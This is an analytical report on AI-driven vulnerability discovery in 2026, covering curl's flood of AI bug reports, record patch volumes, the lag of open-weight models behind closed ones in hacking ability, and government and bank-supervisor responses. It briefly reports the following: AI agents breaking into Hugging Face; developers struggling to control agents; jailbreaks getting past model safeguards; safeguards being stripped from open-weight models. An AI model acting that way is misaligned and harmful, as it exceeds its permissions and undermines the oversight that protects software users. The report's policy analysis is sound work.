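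Curl offered bug bounties to encourage people to spend the long time needed to find flaws. Once AI could produce a plausible report in minutes, the bounties also encouraged people to send nonsense. Curl ended them on 1 February 2026. Reports kept coming, but most were now good. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) calls them "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy".

Good reports take longer to deal with than bad ones. The team can reject a report about an invented function almost at once, but it may need hours or days to decide whether a real bug is also a vulnerability. Stenberg says the fix is usually quick after that. People running the same tools also report the same flaws.

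In his weekly message *Daniel's week* (24 October 2026), Stenberg said about ten new reports were arriving each day, roughly 20 times the rate a year earlier. If each report took one person four hours, 70 reports a week would fill a 40-hour week for all seven people on the 2025 team. The team had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting at the time.

Some people told Stenberg to ignore AI reports. He answered that the flaws are real whoever finds them, and that he and some colleagues have customers who pay for secure releases. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) instead announced that from 26 October people must report curl flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Over 90% of recent reports fell below high severity. This also lets attackers read about minor flaws before a fix exists. Curl also limited each contributor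 to two open proposals for code changes, after a steep rise in proposals written partly with AI.

Other maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. In October the company instead offered projects a way to get reports sooner. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes OSS Scanner, which sends findings straight to projects that sign up, with no human review. Maintainers, rather than Anthropic's contractors, then have to check the findings. Anthropic warns in *OSS Scanner* (2026) that the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with confirmed serious flaws.

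Curl joined anyway. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that on 5 November the project received a single email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of them rated low, and 23 ordinary bugs. Four days later VulnCheck reported on the 34 claims that curl had made public by then. The team had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, accepted six as low-severity ones, and not yet decided on nine. This does not contradict the 94.2% figure, because a bug can be real without being a security problem, and no outside firm had filtered these reports. But the maintainers still had to review them.

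Careful checking seems to help. Cornelißen runs a small AI search and verifies every finding before reporting it. He says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The sample is small and he has an interest in the result, but he acknowledges that the checking limits how many flaws he can report.

### The patch wave

Large companies have more staff to fix flaws, and the firms with early access to Mythos Preview did not become slower at fixing reported ones. They are releasing far more patches. By May, Palo Alto Networks had put over five times as many as usual into one release. Microsoft's totals grew most in the autumn. Its monthly updates fixed 974 vulnerabilities in September, 1,413 in October and 1,093 in November, according to *Single Point of Everything; 4 Important Questions*, a post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University.

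*Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed about ten times as many flaws in September as in a normal month. It fixed more in October alone than in all of 2020, its previous record year, when it fixed 1,261. Microsoft credits language models with finding so many.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that on 1 May Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a "patch wave" and predicted a "forced correction" of technical debt. Technical debt is the old code and postponed repairs that software makers accumulate when they put other work first. He was right that patches would increase, but he gave no figures to compare with Microsoft's totals.

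Microsoft puts many fixes into one update, so its customers do not install 1,413 separate patches, but they do have to check whether the update will break anything. They have good reason to test, because a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024. CERIAS argues that no company's own staff can assess a thousand vulnerabilities a month, decide which matter most and test the fixes while also defending unpatched machines.

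Tyler Reguly of the security firm Fortra suggests that companies first patch the flaws attackers are known to use. Between January and mid-October 2026, Microsoft fixed more than 4,000 vulnerabilities, but the US government added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. Reguly's approach therefore makes patching manageable. But a flaw enters the list only after an attack, so a company that waits for the list has no protection against the earliest attackers.

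### Systems that stay exposed

For some systems the exposure window never closes, or closes years late. Products that their makers no longer support get no patches. Microsoft planned to end security updates for Windows 10 in October 2025, but has extended them twice, now until October 2027. The zero-day it fixed in October 2026 affected both Windows 10 and Windows 11. If Microsoft had fixed only Windows 11, attackers could have used the patch to learn where to look in Windows 10.

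Fixes for embedded devices, meaning computers built into other equipment, depend on more people. Curl runs in cars, televisions and games consoles. When its team releases a fix, each manufacturer has to add the new version to its own software, test it and send it out, and the owner may still have to accept the update. Anthropic's count of 629 patches covers only the first step, the release of a fix.

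Other services, such as the control system of a power station or the older systems that some banks run, cannot stop for an update. One remedy is hot patching, which replaces faulty code in a program while it keeps running. SQ Magazine's *NCSC Warns UK to Prepare for AI-Driven Patch Wave* (2026) lists hot patching and automatic updates for embedded devices among the NCSC's recommendations. Either one helps only if the manufacturer has built it into the product.

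For the remaining systems, Shostack, Schneier and Raghavan all recommend limiting what an intruder can do, for example by dividing a network into small sections. Shostack adds that these changes take longer than patching, so an organisation cannot wait for a serious flaw to appear before starting them.

### Can AI write the patches?

If AI could also write reliable patches, software makers might be able to fix flaws as fast as AI finds them. Shostack argues that the low number of repairs shows AI cannot yet write such patches. If models could be trusted to develop software, he writes, "they ought to be writing patches that work."

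The number of repairs is weak evidence for this, because most of the flaws had not reached maintainers when he wrote, and even a perfect patch would still have needed somebody to review and release it. Reports from people who have read the patches are better evidence. Stenberg finds them usually incomplete, but FFmpeg's developers thanked Anthropic for patches that worked.

A faulty patch can look correct. A model might add the missing size check to the picture app, and the malicious picture would no longer crash it. But if the app also copies pictures somewhere else, such as when it makes thumbnails, the same flaw will remain there. A patch can also be too strict and reject ordinary photos. Rerunning the original proof of concept wouldn't reveal either mistake, so a person who knows the program has to review the patch.

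There seems to be no published failure rate for AI-written patches in everyday use. In DARPA's 2025 contest, AI systems patched 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found, or 80%, but that rate does not measure how many of their attempts failed. Anthropic said in May that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Shostack points out that Anthropic did not say how many flaws those customers had found. The customers were also fixing their own code, so they did not have to wait for a volunteer.

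TNW (2026) reports that in August Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security, including work to automate patching. The rules of a scan it announced at the same time still require a person to review and approve every patch.

### Does the backlog make this a step change?

A backlog can appear suddenly even if discovery improves gradually. Suppose a team can handle 20 reports a week and the number it receives doubles every three months. The team keeps up at five, ten and then 20 reports a week. At 40 it falls behind by 20 a week, so after 13 weeks it has a backlog of 260 reports. After another 13 weeks at 80 reports a week, the backlog is 1,040.

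Something like this happened to curl in 2026. It was a step change in the maintainers' work, but it does not show that the models broke from their earlier trend. Projects also reached their limits at different times, and FFmpeg was already falling behind in August 2025.

The danger is that attackers will find the flaws in the backlog before maintainers fix them. Curl's duplicate reports show that different people using AI often find the same flaws, and Stenberg thinks somebody else would probably have found the 45 in Anthropic's email. But the flaws were in the software before any model found them, so a longer list in Anthropic's files does not by itself make anyone less safe.

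So far there is little sign of attackers doing this. VulnCheck linked 442 published CVEs to Anthropic by November and found that attackers had used two. However, published flaws usually have a fix, so this figure is weak evidence about the thousands still waiting for one. The limit on fixing flaws therefore supports the step-change view by giving reason to expect more risk, particularly for small open-source projects and equipment that is hard to update, but it does not yet show that the harm has occurred.

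## What does the answer change for governments?

Governments have good reason to fund software repair and basic security whether or not AI vulnerability-hunting is a step change. Restricting who may use a model is harder to justify. It helps only if the dangerous ability lies mainly in that model and defenders can make good use of the time before rivals catch up. During 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed models (whose developers keep the parameters private) in cyber skill by about four to seven months. Many of the flaws that defenders had reported were still unfixed when the open-weight models caught up.

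### Which policies depend on the answer

| Policy | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Keeping a model from the public | Attackers cannot get the same ability elsewhere, and defenders use the delay |
| Letting only vetted people use a model for cyber work | The same, and the safeguards stop everyone else |
| Testing models before release | Dangerous ability can grow a lot from one model to the next |
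| Funding repairs, faster patching and basic security | Attackers exploit weaknesses that owners could have fixed |

Whether the models use a new method hardly matters for any of these policies. A government deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know the capability trend, specifically how far that model is ahead of the alternatives. Evidence of a sudden rise in real attacks would make every policy more urgent, but would not show which one to choose.

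Repair and basic security are worthwhile whether or not AI vulnerability-hunting is a step change. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users to build working exploits for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla has reason to shorten the delay between publishing fixes and sending them to users, even if GLM-5.3 is only another small improvement.

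### The case for restricted release

Anthropic argues for restriction on the grounds that it gives defenders a head start. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Project Glasswing provided one. They work for Anthropic, and their evidence is the number of vulnerabilities defenders found, not the number repaired.

Restriction also guards against capabilities the developer has not discovered. Riegler and colleagues, who criticise the policy, concede that a developer's tests show only the least a model can do, because someone with a better scaffold may get more out of it. Mistakes are hardest to correct with open-weight models because, as AISI points out, once people have copies, the developer can no longer monitor their use, ban anyone or withdraw the model.

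### How long does a head start last?

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months in 2025. It gave both kinds of model the same 70 self-contained hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar results. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI trusts this second comparison less because it has few such networks.

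The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested GLM-5.2 separately by downloading the model and running it on its own servers. It scored models on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance of success to about 91%. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also rates the model as equal to Opus 4.6 in cyber skill.

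Epoch AI based its October estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap on its combined index of cyber tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157) and GPT-5.5 (162). Those two GPT models came out in March and April, six to seven months before Epoch AI published its estimate. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so counting from release to release, as AISI does, gives a gap of only four or five months. Epoch AI's estimate is therefore closer to AISI's than it seems. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

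In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held". The institute compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security than its earlier ones. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and released its weights in November.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Gap between releases |
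|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | nearly 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (August) | between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November) | Mythos 5 (June) | about 5 months |

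A single figure doesn't show how models differ from skill to skill. In July, open-weight models were weakest at building complete exploits, the skill that had worried Anthropic most. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2's exploits achieved 21% of the abilities in ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview's achieved 57%. According to NIST, Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, took full control of none of the 41 targets, while the most capable models averaged about 20.

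The Decoder suggests that this weakness may come from distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for attacks, so a rival that copies Claude's answers will collect few examples of exploit-building. If this is right, restricting a skill also slows the companies trying to copy it. The explanation would also fit the smaller gap in general ability, which Epoch AI put at four months in May and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put at 93 days in December. But nobody has shown what Moonshot trained on, and any such protection did not last long. By September, Fasano and colleagues described GLM-5.3 as strong at building complete exploits.

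Mythos Preview's head start over open-weight models lasted between five and seven months. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August, nearly five months after Anthropic's announcement. Fasano and colleagues consider the two models similar in kind, though GLM-5.3 scores five points lower on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches a later Mythos model, followed in November.

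A head start of four to seven months leaves little time for repairs. If a software maker takes the full 90 days before disclosure and its customers take the median of 43 days to install the fix, the customers remain exposed for 133 days after the flaw is discovered. A four-month head start, about 122 days, is too short even for a flaw found on the first day. A seven-month head start, about 213 days, leaves about 80 days to search for flaws. Open-source projects often needed longer.

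### The case against

Critics argue that the ability to find vulnerabilities does not depend on any one model. Cheap models in a good scaffold have found real zero-days, though they have mostly missed the subtler flaws. One reply is that few attackers can build such a scaffold, so keeping the best models from the public still holds back the typical attacker. Riegler and colleagues answer that governments worry mainly about states and organised criminals, who do have experts, and that anyone can use a scaffold once it is published. Attackers were misusing the free testing tool ARTEX within weeks of its release, which supports this last point.

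Controls on a model can also fail to address the system around it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), Amazon executives and National Security Agency reviewers had raised concerns about possible jailbreaks (ways to get round a model's safeguards).

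Anthropic understood that the jailbreak essentially asked the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It replied that the flaws were fairly simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Riegler and colleagues conclude that officials had restricted a model because of what a certain combination of model, prompt and task could do, without an agreed way to measure what the model added. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after CAISI researchers had tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". Those tests assessed whether the safeguards worked, but not whether the models gave foreigners anything new.

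Anthropic has since drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores 0 if a public tool can produce the same result in a similar scaffold, in reasonable time and without extra expert help. Officials could use this comparison to decide whether a restriction would achieve anything, although Anthropic would benefit from low scores.

Riegler and colleagues call restrictions "necessary but not sufficient". They accept that restrictions give defenders time against particular exploits in particular products, but think they help less against the general ability, because it has already spread. Part of their evidence is that GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview in AISI's first comparison. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) used the same results to argue in May that the promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. But that comparison used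 an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was also a closed model, so OpenAI could still monitor and ban its users.

Exclusion also has a drawback. Mosk's comparison suggests that the excluded Chinese firms left flaws in their own products that Mythos Preview could have found. Lenovo computers and Tenda routers are used well beyond China, so those flaws could endanger people in the countries whose companies had access. A supporter of restriction can reply that a model that can find flaws in a company's own routers can also find them in everyone else's, and that Anthropic could not have checked how a Chinese firm used it. The drawback also shrinks as open-weight models improve, because any router maker can download GLM-5.3.

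The June order briefly extended this exclusion to the whole world. One benefit of open-weight models, according to AISI, is that their developers cannot withdraw them. Defenders who had relied on such a model would have kept working during the 18 days when Mythos 5 was unavailable.

### Would an open release in April have been a disaster?

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in the autumn that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April, there would have been more attacks, but the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". He pointed out that little seemed to have changed more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights.

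In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) partly changes his mind after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures and reported break-ins that some people called "Black October". He largely stands by his earlier argument about open models and cyber risks but is nervous about it, and no longer thinks "fine" is the right word for what is coming. He expects an expensive change in how companies maintain software. He notes that he is not a security expert.

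GLM-5.3 is imperfect evidence of what an open release in April would have done. By the end of August, defenders had used Mythos Preview for almost five months, and Microsoft, Google and others had fixed many of the flaws it found. An attacker with the same model in April would have faced software without those fixes. If the months after August are fairly calm, that could mean either that Lambert was right or that the defenders' head start worked.

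### What the US government did

The US administration took months to agree on a response. President Trump withdrew an earlier version of an executive order because of concerns that it would make American AI companies less competitive, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. He signed the final one on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) combines repair with voluntary testing:

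- Within 30 days, the Treasury and the security agencies were to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It coordinates searches for flaws, checks the findings and helps distribute patches.
- Within the same period, the cybersecurity agency CISA was to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, local utilities and similar organisations get security tools, including advanced models where appropriate.
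- Within 60 days, agencies were to create classified tests of cyber skill. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers of those models may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.

The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing. It names no model and cites no test results. Its threshold depends on how skilled a model is, not on how quickly it gained that skill, so it works equally well whether progress is sudden or gradual. The 30-day deadlines do suggest that its drafters thought the risk was urgent.

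The Commerce Department's action ten days later depended much more on the step-change view. Barring foreigners from two models protects the United States only if those models are well ahead of anything foreigners can get elsewhere. The reported evidence was a jailbreak, and Anthropic disputed that it showed such a lead. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the restriction, he wrote that a licence was "no longer required".

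CAISI has supplied most of the government's public evidence about foreign models. It tested GLM-5.2 in July and then Kimi K3, and on 17 September it published an assessment of GLM-5.3, calling it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. These tests measure capability and provide little evidence of whether attackers cause more harm. The results also show why a fixed restriction goes out of date. In July, CAISI described the best open-weight model as "significantly less capable" than the strongest American ones at cyber tasks, but Z.ai announced a much better one a month later.

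In November, the Republican chairs of two U.S. House committees criticized American companies for using Chinese open-weight models. Their report cites Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Companies choose these models because they work well and are cheap and easy to adapt. The chairmen want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

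This argument is about reliance on Chinese suppliers and does not depend on AI vulnerability-hunting being a step change in any sense. The evidence for it is how widely companies use the models. A ban of this kind would not stop attackers, because they do not need federal contracts and can run the same models on their own machines. More American open-weight models would also give attackers more to choose from, unless developers limited the models' cyber skills.

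### What Britain and the European Union did

In Britain, AISI tracks AI progress so that the government can prepare, while the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations. In May, AISI described a "step-change" in what the newest models could do, citing its own time-horizon tests and simulated networks. It thought there was "a critical window to build resilience" before the ability spread.

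The NCSC's advice applies whether or not there has been a step change. The agency has encouraged organisations to get basic security right, use AI in their defences, and prepare for a wave of patches. It has also published guidance on using AI models to find vulnerabilities. Its November report on familiar weaknesses and its December warning of a major step change in offensive capability both support the same precautions.

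The European Union relies on its AI Act, which it adopted in 2024, before the debate over Mythos Preview, and so did not base on a step change. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had duties under the act since August 2025. Riegler and colleagues explain that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about such a model, test it and, if necessary, restrict its availability.

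These powers suit closed models best, because the Commission cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The act also has no clear category for someone who builds a scaffold. The Commission treats a person who modifies a model as its provider only if the change used more than about a third of the computing power of the original training, and building a scaffold uses no training compute. Riegler and colleagues want anyone who assembles such a system and reports what it can do to have a duty to measure it properly, though they admit that attackers would ignore this duty.

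International agreement has been modest. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States and China did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk, so a government can sign it whether or not it believes AI vulnerability-hunting is a step change.

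### From restricted models to vetted users

By the autumn, developers were deciding who could use a model for which purpose, instead of withholding it from the public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their most capable models for exploits. Z.ai also limited GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners at first, but two weeks later it released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use them.

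Z.ai's own results explain its caution. The company reported that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Among the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench, only those two beat GLM-5.3. Two weeks might be enough time to evaluate a model, but not to fix many of the vulnerabilities it finds.

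Vetting works only if safeguards stop people who have not registered. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never got past those of the Claude models. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but CAISI had found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2. That model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to build an exploit in ten tasks that stated no malicious purpose. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards completely. Even with closed models, the NCSC found that attackers had bought access through illegal resellers.

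Vetted access to a closed model is most useful while the model can do things that open-weight models can't. In October, the best closed models scored 171 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 160 for GLM-5.3. In December, neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could finish AISI's hardest simulated network, but both of OpenAI's Astra models had broken through Zero Energy. If the gap stays at AISI's estimate of four to seven months, an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra, released in September, between January and April 2027. AISI cautioned in July that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the most recent jumps.

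## What does the answer change for banks and their supervisors?

Most of what supervisors have asked banks to do since April is worth doing whether or not AI vulnerability-hunting is a step change. The answer matters mainly for decisions about emergency measures, such as installing patches with less testing, postponing inspections to free staff for repairs, or depending on one developer's best model. Evidence from banks' own systems would help most with those decisions, but little of it is public.

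### Why banks are a special case

The European Systemic Risk Board watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) gives several reasons why defenders in finance gain less from AI than attackers do. Banks still run old systems whose designers often gave little thought to security. They also depend on suppliers and open-source projects that may be slow to produce patches. Regulators require banks to assess and test changes before making them, which prevents accidents but delays repairs.

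Some of a bank's software is private. Outside researchers cannot search its source code as they search curl's, so the bank has to find the flaws itself. Outside attackers usually cannot search the code either.

Testing protects banks from faulty patches. The ESRB cites an estimate that CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 cost the 500 largest US companies more than $5 billion. A bank therefore has to weigh the risk of an outage from an untested patch against the risk of a break-in while it tests.

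Suppose that installing a patch at once carries a 1% chance of an outage costing £10 million, and that ten days of testing would cut this to 0.1%. Testing saves £90,000 on average but leaves the flaw open for ten more days. If a break-in would cost £50 million, testing is worthwhile only when:

10 × daily chance of a break-in × £50 million < £90,000

The two sides are equal when the daily chance is 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600. The figures are invented, but they show that a bank needs to know how likely somebody is to break into a particular system on a given day. The total number of flaws in the world's software doesn't give that probability. A bank might sensibly patch its public website within hours and spend ten days testing a patch for an internal system that few people can reach.

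Shared suppliers create a different problem, because they can make the financial system much less reliable without making any single bank less reliable. Suppose each of ten banks has a 1% chance of a serious outage in any month. If the outages are independent, three or more banks will have one in the same month about once every 9,000 months. If all ten rely on one supplier, and only its failures cause outages, all ten will have one together about once every 100 months.

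Joint failures can also increase much faster than single ones. If AI-assisted attacks doubled each independent bank's chance of an outage to 2%, three or more would fail together in about one month in 1,160, more than seven times as often as before. The ESRB makes a similar argument without numbers, writing that financial stability relies on attacks rarely succeeding and seldom overlapping.

A failure at one bank can spread because other banks and businesses are waiting for its payments. Some systems that transfer money and securities between banks have no ready substitute. Customers may also lose confidence and move their money elsewhere. The ESRB thinks either a single long outage or repeated short ones could cause this.

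Smaller banks are in a weaker position, because security staff and software have large fixed costs. In one of the ESRB's scenarios, criminals use AI to steal from small banks and cryptocurrency firms. Several of the cryptocurrency firms suffer catastrophic damage and one bank fails, but the wider system absorbs the losses. The scenario illustrates how harm could spread, and the ESRB attaches no probability to it.

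In *A Mythos moment?*, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, add a reason for governments to get involved. They point out that a bank that finds a flaw in shared software pays the whole cost of the search, while every other user benefits. Banks may therefore search too little, and coordinated searches would help. This argument holds at any level of AI capability.

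### What officials concluded, and from what evidence

The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) advises the finance ministers and central bank governors of seven large economies. Six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it called AI "the latest in a continuum" of technologies.

The tone changed in April, when Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell called in the heads of the largest US banks. Outsiders could check little of what Anthropic had reported about its model. But the two officials did not need much proof to call a meeting, because a meeting takes little effort and, if the reports were right, the banks needed to know quickly.

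On 15 May the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, issued a joint statement describing frontier models as a "step-change in capability" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Firms must take action to prevent AI-driven attacks*). According to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), they also said that the models were already more capable than a skilled practitioner and worked faster, at greater scale and at lower cost.

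The AI Security Institute's tests had by then broadly supported these claims about capability, but the claims don't show that attacks on banks had increased. The comparison with a skilled practitioner is also too general, because the FCA later found that firms still needed specialists to check the models' findings.

The International Monetary Fund went further that month and warned of a possible shock to the whole economy. City AM's *IMF warns AI cyberattacks could trigger global financial crisis* reports that the fund also thought AI could become one of the industry's most powerful defences.

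In July the ESRB issued a formal warning. Its accompanying report described a "structural increase" in cyber risk to the whole EU financial system and a decisive advantage for attackers in the short to medium term. The ESRB expected the models to help defenders more in the longer term. It acknowledged having little data on how the models performed outside tests.

The ESRB's main evidence on capability was The Last Ones, the institute's simulated company network. The ESRB wrote that the newest models could complete every step, whereas models from late 2025 had completed 34% on average. This compares the newest models' best attempts with the older models' average. The early version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps, or 69%, so the average roughly doubled. That is still a large improvement, but nobody was defending the network.

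Aldasoro and colleagues used the same tests to estimate that each attempt at a full attack takes about 100 million tokens, which would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. The stronger version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, so each success would cost about $8,000 to $17,000. Only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had finished the range at the time, so a $100 attempt with a cheap model might have failed.

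They also reported that the number of critical vulnerabilities published each day had risen from about 10 in 2022–25 to almost 20 after 1 April 2026. They urged caution in interpreting this, because the count also depends on how much software exists and how many people are searching it for flaws.

In August Andrew Bailey wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. Bailey is governor of the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally. According to FStech's *Andrew Bailey warns frontier AI could accelerate cyber threats*, he called frontier AI one of the most significant emerging risks to financial stability because it could increase the speed, scale and sophistication of cyberattacks, though he did not report that it had already caused harm.

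*When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper published by the BIS on 9 September, calls the models a "game changer". This is not an official BIS position. The paper cites results from simulated networks and exploit-building tests, as well as some real incidents. Neither of the two main incidents involved a bank. In one, a single attacker used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. That was before Mythos Preview, and ordinary precautions such as patching and changing passwords could have dealt with many of the weaknesses. The other was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

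Crisanto and colleagues call frontier AI a step change in cyber risk, mainly because of its speed, scale and autonomy, but conclude that it doesn't fundamentally change the foundations of cyber resilience. These judgements are compatible because a much faster attack can still fail against a bank that has patched the flaw, divided up its network and practised restoring its systems.

By November officials were paying more attention to how widely the ability to find vulnerabilities with AI had spread. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England judged that AI was making cyber risk a more prominent threat to financial stability. It cited better AI agents and open-weight models, incidents in which developers struggled to control agents, and the financial system's growing reliance on common technologies and providers. That reliance would be dangerous even if Mythos Preview had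 been exactly as capable as earlier trends predicted.

### A deadline in Europe, advice in Britain

None of the authorities in the table below created a new set of rules for AI attacks. They differ mainly in how much they require banks to do.

| Authority | Action in 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank (ECB) | July letter asking banks for an action plan by 31 October | Relies on existing EU law |
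| Bank of England, FCA and Treasury | May joint statement | No new requirements, but indicates how supervisors will apply existing ones |
| Bank of England and UK regulators | November list of effective practices | Voluntary |
| US Federal Reserve | Speech in May and testimony to Congress in June | None |
| Hong Kong Monetary Authority | June circular telling banks to review their defences | Supervisory reminder |
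| BaFin, Germany's financial regulator | Short, targeted IT inspections | Uses existing supervision |

The ECB directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. On 7 July, Claudia Buch, who chairs its supervisory board, sent their chief executives a letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), that called for plans with specific measures, resources, responsibilities and dates. She relied on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a 2022 EU law on how financial firms manage technology risks.

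The ECB's immediate priorities for banks were to protect internet-facing systems, patch faster, improve monitoring and check that suppliers were ready. In the longer term, it wanted banks to replace unsupported technology, divide networks into sections and practise recovering from attacks. It also told them to fix weaknesses that supervisors had already found, including in a 2024 cyber resilience stress test.

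Buch based these demands on her view that AI makes existing risks materialise faster and on a larger scale, although it does "not introduce entirely new risks". She called this a long-term shift that did not depend on any single tool.

The timetable fits that description better than it fits an emergency. Banks had 116 days, until the end of October, to send their plans. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 about two months before the deadline, so attackers could download a model roughly comparable to Mythos Preview while some banks may still have been writing their plans. That deadline would have been too late if the ECB had expected a sudden wave of attacks as soon as such a model appeared. However, Buch also told banks to start assessing the threat and fixing known weaknesses immediately.

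The ECB said it would compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks, but it did not promise in the letter to publish them. The conclusions could be valuable evidence, particularly if they show how long banks take to patch exposed systems, but they would be based on plans, which record only what banks intend to do.

Preparing plans also takes time from people who could be making repairs. AFME, a lobby group for banks and other firms in Europe's financial markets, asked the ECB to delay inspections and penetration tests and to cancel an annual questionnaire on technology risks. The ECB moved the questionnaire's deadline from September to February 2027 and said it would consider changes to inspections case by case.

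Britain relied more on advice. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) describes the May statement as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules. The effective practices of 19 November carry even less weight because, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026), they are not part of the regulators' formal expectations. The regulators are consulting separately until 26 February 2027 on general cyber-risk guidance, which won't add rules either.

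Many firms scan for flaws and fix them periodically, but in the November practices the regulators want them to look continuously for anything an attacker could use, including misconfigurations, starting with systems that outsiders can reach. This approach is well suited to the attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described in November, which mostly exploited familiar weaknesses such as forgotten access keys.

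The regulators also encourage automatic patching, especially hot patching. They warn that an AI model may give different answers when it examines the same system twice, so people need to check its findings. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said, "Our response shouldn't always be more rules."

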